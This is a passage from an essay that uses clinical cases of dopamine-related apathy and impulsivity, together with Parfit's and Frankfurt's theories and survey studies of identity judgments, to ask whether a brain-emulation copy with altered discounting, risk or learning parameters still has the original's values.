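*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man whose strokes had damaged part of his basal ganglia on both sides. He had been outgoing and loved music. After the strokes, he stayed at home waiting for his flatmates to cook, lost his job, did not apply for unemployment benefit and never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". His intelligence was normal and he was not depressed. He scored 8 out of 12 on an apathy scale, where anything above 4 is abnormal.

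In one test, KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green and had to move his eyes to a target once it was green. The reward in pence fell quickly with the delay t, in thousandths of a second:

reward = 150 e^(−t/100).

Someone who waited for the green light and moved 280 milliseconds later earned about 9p. Someone who anticipated the light and moved 63 milliseconds after it earned about 80p, but moving too early cost 10p. Healthy volunteers took this gamble in 42 per cent of their movements, compared with 8 per cent for KD. The volunteers also anticipated the light more with experience, while KD's behaviour did not change over 500 trials.

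This could have been caution or a failure to learn, so a second test removed the penalty. Targets appeared on the left or right, and for a while only one side paid. Volunteers looked slightly faster towards the side that paid, but KD was equally fast to both. Adam and colleagues then gave him levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. They later stopped it for four weeks before trying ropinirole, a dopamine agonist, which acts directly on dopamine receptors.

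| | Time saved when moving to the paying side | Earnings per trial, traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 13 ms | 18p |
| KD, before treatment | 1 ms | 14p |
| KD, after months on levodopa | 36 ms | 23p |
| KD, off medication | No significant difference | 14p |
| KD, on ropinirole | 25 ms | 27p |

The first dose of levodopa helped KD within an hour, but the same dose had no measurable effect on healthy volunteers. His gains largely disappeared when he stopped taking the drug, so practice can't explain them. On ropinirole he talked more, took an interest in events and found a job, and his apathy score fell to 4.

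These results don't show directly whether the drugs restored what KD cared about or his ability to act on it. He may have come to want the rewards more, or the effort of getting them may have seemed smaller. Adam and colleagues consider both possibilities, and the eye movements are consistent with either, since moving faster takes effort too. Group studies are ambiguous in the same way. *Reward sensitivity and action in Parkinson’s disease patients with and without apathy* reports that apathetic patients were less willing to make a physical effort for a reward, especially a small one, and that dopamine treatment made them more willing.

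KD's daily life suggests that he had partly stopped caring. People who only have trouble starting things usually still talk about their plans, but KD brought up no topics in conversation and seemed little troubled by how he had changed. The music system is harder to interpret. If a flatmate had set it up and KD had listened with his old pleasure, that would suggest he still loved music but had found the setup too much trouble.

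### Gambling on dopamine agonists

Dopamine agonists, like the one that helped KD, can also lead people to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. People with Parkinson's disease often take these drugs to help them move. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a study of 3,090 people with Parkinson's and found that 13.6 per cent had at least one of these four disorders, including 5.0 per cent with problem gambling. Among patients taking an agonist, 17.1 per cent had at least one of the disorders, compared with 6.9 per cent of the others.

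*The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a more recent European survey, found impulsive behaviour in about 45 per cent of patients, but it also counted excessive hobbies and overuse of medication. It found gambling in 4.2 per cent, close to Weintraub and colleagues' figure, but binge eating in 23.2 per cent, compared with their 4.3. Estimates therefore depend heavily on how researchers decide when overeating counts as a disorder. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of 2.6 to 34.8 per cent for all such disorders in Parkinson's disease.

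The behaviour can seem out of character, because clinicians generally describe people with Parkinson's disease as cautious, punctual and introverted (*The role of dopamine in risk taking*). Yet patients usually enjoy what they are doing. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* lists both pleasure and reduced control among the core features, and lying to others among the signs of a gambling disorder. The pleasure suggests that the patient wants to gamble, but the reduced control suggests that he is also failing at something else he wants, such as keeping his home.

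Families have faced debts and criminal charges, and some patients have sued drug companies. In 2012 a French appeal court ordered GlaxoSmithKline to pay about €197,000 to a man who had gambled away his family's savings while taking ropinirole. He said he stopped gambling when he came off the drug. The court held the company responsible for failing to warn him. It did not have to decide whether the drug had given him a new desire or weakened his resistance to an old one, since a warning would have been useful to him in either case.

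### Mania or immobility

Deep brain stimulation can relieve Parkinson's disease but occasionally causes mania. Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported in 2004 on a 62-year-old Dutch patient who could move well with his stimulator on but became manic and ran up large debts. Drugs did not control the mania. With the stimulator off, he was mentally competent but so disabled that he needed a nursing home. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

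His choice, made while he was able to decide, shows that he preferred moving freely to keeping that ability. He still may not have approved of what he did when manic. Someone may accept a drug that causes nausea without wanting to be sick, and he agreed to live where the staff could limit the damage.

Such cases have led to a large literature on whether stimulation changes personality. Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues objected in 2018 that much of it rested on a small number of first-hand studies and much speculation. Personality changes after the operation may also have other causes. Doctors often reduce a patient's dopamine drugs afterwards, and Adam and colleagues cite a study in which some patients then became apathetic and recovered on ropinirole, though a family could easily have blamed the stimulation.

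### Symptoms and disliked traits

KD and the French patient both took more risks on ropinirole. KD's doctors counted this as part of his recovery, but everyone called it a side effect in the French patient. A critic might say that clinicians call a parameter a symptom when they dislike its results. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Gatto and Aldinio, 2019) gives this criticism some support by defining the disorders as failures to resist impulses that are ultimately harmful. Fewer people would look for a disorder in a patient whose impulses led only to a tidy garden. Doctors are sensible to treat what harms people, but the harm doesn't show whether a trait belongs to someone's values or abilities.

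One reply is that symptoms have an onset. KD changed after his strokes and the gambler changed after his prescription, unlike someone who has gambled all his life. But people also change suddenly when they have a child or lose a parent, and we don't usually call their new priorities symptoms. KD's renewed interest in work also had an onset, a few weeks into his treatment. And some patients have no earlier adult self to compare with. In a judgment from The National Archives, a man called AS suffered a brain injury at the age of six and took reckless risks as a child and as an adult.

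Doctors' ability to reverse a symptom also doesn't show which state reflects the person's values. Stopping ropinirole ended the French patient's gambling, but stopping levodopa took away KD's response to reward. In both cases, whether the patient was taking the drug determined which state they were in.

The patient's own later view is better evidence. Hindmarch and colleagues describe Abraham Rudnick's proposal to ask people who have recovered from depression how they would want doctors to treat another episode. These people have experienced both states, and the illness isn't affecting them when they answer. The method can't help in a first episode. It also assumes that the recovered person should have the final say, but like the man who regretted his sugary drinks, that person may only be weighing things differently now.

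People who reject a behaviour while they are still inclined to it give better evidence that it is a failing by their own standards. If a gambler gives his wife his bank card while he is taking ropinirole, his gambling is a failing by a standard he holds at the time. If he defends his gambling while taking the drug but is ashamed of it afterwards, his doctors have to choose which view to trust. Verlander told the court that she would probably blow the cash, and she didn't object when her lawyers asked for a ruling that she couldn't conduct her own case. Her acceptance of that request is better evidence that her impulsiveness was a failing by her own standards than her answer about the prize money, unless she agreed with her lawyers on impulse too.

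## Whether a copy with changed parameters keeps the person and the values

The original and the copy disagree about the $60. Doctors who have to choose between what a gambler says on a drug and what he says off it are dealing with one man, but the original and the copy are two, and neither is ill. Before taking sides, we need to separate whether the copy is the same person as the original from whether it has the same values. A woman who loses her faith at forty is still the same person, though her values have changed, and twins can agree about everything important and still be two people.

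### Ties between one self and another

As Ahmed explains, the philosopher Derek Parfit analysed personal identity by counting the direct psychological connections between a person at one time and a person at another. Examples include remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, and keeping a belief, a desire or a character trait. More connections mean greater psychological connectedness, which Parfit called strong if there are at least half as many connections as hold from one day to the next in almost anybody's life. A woman of eighty may not be strongly connected to the girl she was at eight, but a chain of strongly connected days joins them, and Parfit called this continuity.

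By this count, the copy is about as close to the original as the original is to itself a day earlier. A new k will change many small preferences about timing but leave the memories, beliefs, loves and plans in place. Parfit allowed that some connections, such as distinctive ones, might count for more than others. Even so, the copy would fall below half only if k outweighed most of what is in a person's mind.

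Parfit held that a later person is the same person as an earlier one only if nobody else is also continuous with the earlier one. The copy is therefore a different person while the original is alive, however good the copying. But Parfit also held that connectedness and continuity are what fundamentally matter, and the original's survival does not deprive the copy of either.

So the impatient copy keeps nearly everything that Parfit thought important about remaining the same person. Counting its psychological connections tells us little about its values, because a father's love for his daughter and his memory of a red car both count as connections of the same general kind. In a related debate in psychology, Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom distinguish being the same person from being similar, which they understand as sharing features. Urminsky and Bartels reply that the number of shared features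 isn't always the best predictor of whether people will see someone as continuous over time.

### Desires a person stands behind

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that persons are distinctive in having desires about their own desires. He imagined two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants a different desire to move him to act. The willing addict is happy with his craving and would try to renew it if it began to fade. Frankfurt also described a "wanton", who follows whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one that is.

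The copy could be like any of Frankfurt's three addicts. If it takes the $60 but wishes it were the sort of person who waits, its impatience is like the unwilling addict's craving, a force it has to deal with rather than a standard by which it judges its life. If the copy is glad to live for the present, its impatience is much more like a value. If it has never thought about the matter, Frankfurt's test doesn't settle whether its impatience is a value. This may be the most common case, since few people have an opinion about how steeply they discount.

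Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should count as the person's own view. The unwilling addict might also wish that he cared less about being sober. Frankfurt later answered that a person can endorse a desire wholeheartedly, with no doubt that would reopen the question. This describes some people well, but changing k could also change what the copy endorses wholeheartedly, because much of the appeal of patience lies in later benefits.

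### Moral change and the families of patients

When people judge whether someone is still the same person, they give some features much more weight than others. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked 148 Americans about a man called Jim who has a partial brain transplant after an accident. Each participant read one account of how the operation had affected Jim's mind, then rated the statement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 if his mind was unchanged, 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects, and 3.7 if he had lost either the memories of his own life or his desires. Only losing his moral conscience moved the average past the neutral point of 4, to 4.8. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *The essential moral self*, records that Feldman and Wong successfully replicated the research in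 2025.

Families of real patients gave answers similar to those prompted by stories about brain transplants, which may bring out odd intuitions. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 people close to someone with a degenerative brain disease, three quarters of them spouses or partners. Some patients had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour. Others had Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. The families reported about the same harm to daily life in all three groups. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how far the patient was still the same person underneath. The averages were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia.

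Changes in moral traits such as honesty and loyalty predicted these judgments far better than anything else. With the other symptoms held constant, each additional standard deviation of moral change went with 0.73 standard deviations more perceived identity change. The figure for language problems was 0.15, while memory loss, depression and changes in other personality traits had no measurable effect. Memory loss may still matter somewhat. Among the 114 Alzheimer's patients, its coefficient was 0.28, about half that for moral change, but the group was too small to show whether the effect was real. The same relative rated both moral change and identity change, so someone who felt estranged from a patient may have judged the patient's character more harshly.

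Neither study included questions about impatience. The closest evidence comes from another of Strohminger and Nichols's experiments, in which people imagined seeing a friend again after forty years and rated how much each change in him would alter his true self.

| Change in the friend | Effect on his true self (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Moral traits, on average | 62 |
| Adventurous | 50 |
| Better at planning ahead | 39 |
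| A slow learner | 37 |

The traits closest to our three parameters all score below the average for moral traits, but their scores depend on how we describe them. When participants guessed which traits would survive reincarnation, they chose "brave" in 69 per cent of the pairings that included it and "cautious" in only 28 per cent. Both words describe an attitude to risk, but "brave" sounds like a virtue and "cautious" sounds like a matter of temperament.

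Impatience probably works the same way. A copy that takes the $60 affects only its own future, and its family might find the change merely irritating. If the same k leads it to spend the children's school fees, the family will say it has become selfish and is no longer the person they knew. In the dementia survey, weaker inhibitions and indifference to one's surroundings were among the symptoms that went together with antisocial behaviour and lost empathy. A separate item for decreased motivation had no measurable effect among patients with frontotemporal dementia.

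These studies show what makes people feel that someone has changed, not what that person now cares about. The feeling also depends on who is judging. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, people who score higher for psychopathic traits give morality less extra weight than others do, or none, when they judge identity.

### People who expect to become someone else

The influence also runs from beliefs about identity to patience. In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) approached 141 students a week or two before graduation. Some read that graduating radically changes a person's core identity, and others read that identity stays remarkably stable. All then chose between a $120 gift card in a week and cards worth between $120 and $240 in a year, with a real chance of receiving one of their choices. Those who had read that they would change were less willing to wait.

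In a further experiment, Bartels and Urminsky found the effect even where uncertainty about future tastes should have made no difference. In another, people's existing sense of connection to their future selves predicted their choices three weeks later. Shane Frederick had found no such correlation in 2002, so it may depend on how researchers measure connectedness. The graduation experiment avoids that problem because the researchers created the differences in connectedness themselves.

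A new copy has an unusual reason to wonder how long its character will last. If its makers told it that copying tends to change people, it might take the $60 for that reason alone, even if every circuit in its brain were correct. It might then see its impatience as a sign that it was already changing, and become even less patient. Nobody has tested whether this loop occurs, but because it could, we can't treat k and the sense of identity as independent.

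Parfit thought that weaker ties could justify caring less, because when what matters holds to a lesser degree, "it cannot be irrational to care less". But fading ties can hardly justify the amount of discounting in our example. For them to explain the copy's weight of 0.4 for a reward in thirty days, the copy would have to expect to lose 60 per cent of its ties within a month. It would then not be strongly connected, in Parfit's sense, to itself next month. The original would have to expect to lose 23 per cent. Neither figure is believable for a healthy adult.

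Ahmed argues that the justification has a further fault, which is that anyone who follows it will accept bad bargains. Different ties fade at different speeds. Suppose Alice's concern for her future depends equally on memories, half of which she loses each day, and character traits, a fifth of which she loses each day. The rates are absurdly fast, but slower ones would give the same pattern. The share of her present self that remains after T days is then

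½ × 0.5^T + ½ × 0.8^T.

This is 0.65 after one day, 0.445 after two and 0.3185 after three. A day's delay starting tomorrow therefore multiplies a good's value by 0.445/0.65, or 0.68, while a day's delay starting in two days multiplies it by 0.72. Alice loses the memories first, so the further ahead she looks, the more her concern depends on traits that last.

On Monday, Alice will give up 70 units of well-being on Wednesday for 100 on Thursday, because she values the 100 at about 72 of Wednesday's units. On Tuesday, with Wednesday only a day away, she values the same 100 at about 68, so she trades them back for 69 on Wednesday. She has lost one unit, though nobody deceived her, and she would lose it even if she had foreseen both offers.

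Adding that Alice also cares about continuity doesn't help, since continuity acts like one more tie that never fades. She would avoid the loss if she grew more patient at exactly the right pace as she aged, but Ahmed sees no reason why the years she has already lived should affect how much she cares about next week. She doesn't need to know the exact rates, only that traits generally outlast memories of ordinary days.

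Callender pointed out that few of us will ever meet a trader who can exploit hyperbolic discounting, but Ahmed's argument is still awkward for anyone defending the copy on Parfit's grounds. The hyperbolic copy discounts in the pattern that fading ties would produce, but it also accepts the bad bargains. The exponential copy avoids them, but fading ties would justify its discounting only if they all faded at the same rate.

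### What an emulation has to reproduce

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, define a successful copy without settling questions of identity. They call an emulation successful if it produces the same outward behaviour and results as the original, perhaps at a different speed. Because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, even two excellent copies would diverge, so the copy's behaviour only has to stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise. They suggest that an error in a parameter might make no practical difference if it is smaller than the noise in the brain.

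A fivefold error in k would almost certainly be too large. In the example of noisy foresight, the original took the $60 about a third of the time and the copy about two thirds. We would learn very little from one choice, but in thirty we would expect the original to take the $60 about ten times and the copy about twenty. The impatient copy therefore fails as an emulation whether k is a value or a capacity. The workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap deliberately left questions of identity aside.

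Zanichelli and colleagues likewise state that their 2025 report does not deal with consciousness or with whether an emulation would preserve personality. But they list "personality-defining characteristics" among the outputs for judging a model, along with how long it can go on learning, from seconds to years. Their scale for neuromodulation runs from none to several interacting systems with feedback. They leave open whether a faithful emulation would also need hormones, peptides or glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. If some hormone affects patience, a copy without a body might lack that effect even if its makers had copied the brain perfectly.

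People who hope to preserve brains for later revival may rely on evidence that would miss such errors. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work in that field. Seventeen said that traceable connections between neurons would convince them that the information critical for personal identity and most long-term memories had probably survived. Only nine said the same of detailed molecular measurements. A brain with traceable connections could still produce the impatient copy. The respondents also disagreed about whether an emulation would count as reviving the person.

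### The copies under the four positions

All four positions can accept that both copies keep nearly all of the original's psychological ties. They disagree about what else has changed.

| Position | The copy that takes $60 today | The copy that takes the sure $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters are values | It cares less about later goods | It wants chances, or further dollars, differently |
| Parameters are limits | It wants what the original wants but foresees it less clearly | It wants what the original wants but has a rougher sense of number |
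| Parameters are ways of pursuing ends | No natural place, since the payment is certain | It has the same ends and skills but a different strategy |
| No fact separates the two | Several descriptions fit, and the purpose decides | Several descriptions fit, and the purpose decides |

We can still answer some practical questions about the last row. If the original wants someone to bargain on its behalf, neither copy will do. A court deciding whether the impatient copy may manage its own savings can ask whether the copy is able to weigh next month against today, without deciding how much next month should count. An engineer checking the scanner only needs to know that k came out wrong.

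The first two positions also make different predictions. If a copy only lacks foresight or a sense of number, the right help should make it choose as the original does.

### Information, practice, time and commitment

We can first give the impatient copy full information, time to think and practice at waiting. If copying doesn't make people unstable, we should also tell it so, in case it is neglecting a future self it expects to lose. If it then starts to wait, it probably had the original's values all along, unless the practice taught it to care more about next month.

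Suppose the copy discounts exponentially and nothing we tell it changes its preference. That preference doesn't depend on the date, so the copy has no use for a device that would commit it to waiting. The preference would look like a settled value if the copy didn't also plan to save for old age. At a daily γ of 0.970, $100,000 in a year is worth about $1.50 today, so no sacrifice for a pension could seem worthwhile. Even the original, if it discounted everything exponentially at the rate that fits its own choice, would value that sum at only about $4,000. Nobody who saves for old age can apply such a rate to everything.

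We can show the copy this arithmetic. If it is unconcerned and drops the pension plan, it had already stopped caring about its later years and was only repeating the original's words, so its values have changed. If the result horrifies it and it asks for help, the plan reflects what it values, and its k is an obstacle to acting on that. If it says that the plan matters to it but $60 is too small a sum to count, we would have to conclude that its k for small payments never measured how much it cared about the future.

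The hyperbolic copy does have a use for commitment. A month before the choice, it values the $100 at $1 more than the $60, so it would pay up to $1 to lock in the $100. When the $60 falls due, it would pay up to $20 to escape that commitment. The second figure is larger only because the money is now close, so it doesn't establish which wish matters more to the copy. The copy's response to the conflict is better evidence. If it seeks out ways to commit itself and is annoyed with itself whenever it escapes one, its impatience is a failing by its own standards. If it resents commitments as interference, even when no payment is due, it no longer shares the original's ideal of patience.

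We would explain to the cautious copy that the coin flip pays $50 on average, let it check the arithmetic with pencil and paper, and let it watch a few hundred flips. A copy that had misjudged the sizes of the prizes should now gamble. One that merely has Buchak's risk function r(p) = p² will still take the $40, but practice may lead it to ask about several flips at once.

Squaring the chance of getting at least a given amount has the same effect as playing the gamble twice and keeping the worse result. For one coin flip for $100, the worse result averages $25, which matches Buchak's formula. A hundred flips pay $5,000 on average, and the worse of two such runs averages about $4,720, while taking the sure $40 a hundred times pays $4,000. The copy that prefers the sure $40 to a single flip would therefore still commit to a hundred flips, as the original would.

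But if it sees each result as it goes along, it will want to refuse the last flip, whatever it has won so far. If it foresees this, it will want to refuse the flip before for the same reason, and so on back to the first. So this copy too would pay to commit itself in advance to all hundred flips. Commitment doesn't remove its caution, but the two would then make the same choices over a hundred flips. That is easier to explain if they differ in strategy than if the copy hates gambling. A copy that calmly refused all hundred flips together, knowing that they pay less than $4,000 in fewer than one run in fifty, would be more likely to dislike gambling for its own sake.

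Bernheim and colleagues would accept the copy's judgment at this point. But the copy may still regret a difference that remains after so much help.

### Asking for the old parameter back

Suppose technicians offer to reset the copy's k to the original's for $15 today, which would lead the copy to make choices that earn it an extra $40 in sixty days. Each uses its own k, the parameter in dispute, to value that $40. The original values it at $25 today and thinks the reset is worth buying, while the copy values it at $10 and declines.

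We can avoid some of this circularity. If the $15 is also due in sixty days, the delay affects cost and benefit alike, and even a very impatient copy should see a good bargain. A copy that still refuses must have some other objection, perhaps that it doesn't want to become someone who waits. Similarly, we should offer the cautious copy a reset that is certain to work, or it may refuse only because the operation could go wrong.

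An answer that goes against the changed parameter is stronger evidence than one that agrees with it. If the impatient copy gives something up today to become patient later, or the cautious copy accepts a risky operation to become bolder, the parameter can't explain the request, so something else the copy cares about must be strong enough to overcome it. A refusal is harder to interpret because people tend to approve of whichever state they are in. Doctors face the same problem when they ask recovered patients about treatment for a future episode. If the copy refuses when the terms favor neither choice, understands what it is giving up and never tries to work around its own impatience, we have no remaining reason to call the impatience a fault.

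The original's wishes determine whether it got the copy it asked for. If the original wanted a successor to finish a forty-year project, a copy that can't wait a month is no use, whether k counts as a value or a capacity. But the original has no special insight into what is good for the copy. Under Parfit's strict rule, they are two people while both are alive, and the copy has about as much reason to obey the original as to obey a twin who knows it very well.

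### A copy more patient than the original

If the copying error instead reduces k from 0.01 to 0.002 per day, the copy values $100 in thirty days at about $94. It would therefore turn down $80 today and wait for the $100, whereas the original would take the $80. The error changes k by the same factor as before, but hardly anyone would call this copy damaged.

Strohminger and colleagues (2017) review evidence that people think of the true self as good and moral. This habit could mislead us into feeling that the patient copy is the original at its best and the impatient copy is the original held back by something, when we have learned only that we admire patience. Bystanders who approve of a change should be as ready as those who regret it to ask whether it altered what the person wants.

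At some point, extra patience stops helping the original get what it wants and starts giving it a different life. Patience is therefore not simply an ability like foresight, more of which should serve the same ends at least as well. Suppose someone has no impatience, earns interest on her savings and expects to live for a very long time. Waiting another year always buys her more, so she never has a reason to spend anything. Better foresight wouldn't have this effect, because it would only tell her more accurately what each purchase would be like.

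We would have to ask the original to find that point. Many people wish they were more patient, and if the original is one of them, the new k corrects a failing she already recognised. But an original who has thought about it and likes to enjoy her money while she is young would have a legitimate complaint, because her copy will live more prudently than she does for the sake of an older self she cares about less than the copy does.

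### Values that change later

The copy with a learning rate of 0.5 would pass nearly every test on its first day. It loves the same people, enjoys each $10 as much as the original does, and at first has the same expectations about everything it knows.

In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) proposes a way to describe the error. He divides a personality into six components and separates dispositions, which include values and style, from update dynamics, the way experience changes the system. Copying the dispositions correctly doesn't guarantee that the update dynamics will be correct too. Brunet suggests that strangers in a short conversation would mostly notice dispositions, while a spouse would notice over months how the copy changed. He knows of no study in which anyone has spent weeks or months with such a copy.

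Suppose the original and the copy both expect 10 units of enjoyment from their weekly choir and 2 from an evening at home. Then they each sit through a dreadful rehearsal worth −10. The original's estimate falls to 8, so it goes back the next week. The copy has a higher learning rate, so its estimate falls to 0 and it stays at home, where it never finds out that the rehearsal was unusually bad. At first only their expectations diverge, but people often come to love for its own sake something they started for fun. Ten years later, singing may be one of the things the original cares about most and mean nothing to the copy, even though the scanner changed none of the copy's values.

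A perfect copy could also give up singing after one unlucky evening, so divergence alone doesn't prove a fault. Brunet therefore argues that we should compare a copy with the whole range of lives the original might have led. A wrong learning rate changes that range. If many copies estimate the same unchanging quantity from noisy experience, the standard deviation of their estimates ends up at about 23 per cent of that of the noise with a learning rate of 0.1, and 58 per cent with a rate of 0.5. We might never be able to say that one copy's new tastes came from the error, even if a hundred such copies differed from one another far more than they should.

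A high learning rate also weakens the psychological connections that Parfit counted. After ten new experiences, an old estimate still makes up 35 per cent of the original's current estimate, but only 0.1 per cent of the copy's. If attachments fade at anything like these rates, the copy will have less in common with its later self than the original has with its own. Bartels and Urminsky's experiments suggest that the copy would become less willing to wait once it noticed this, and might take the $60 even though its makers had copied k correctly.
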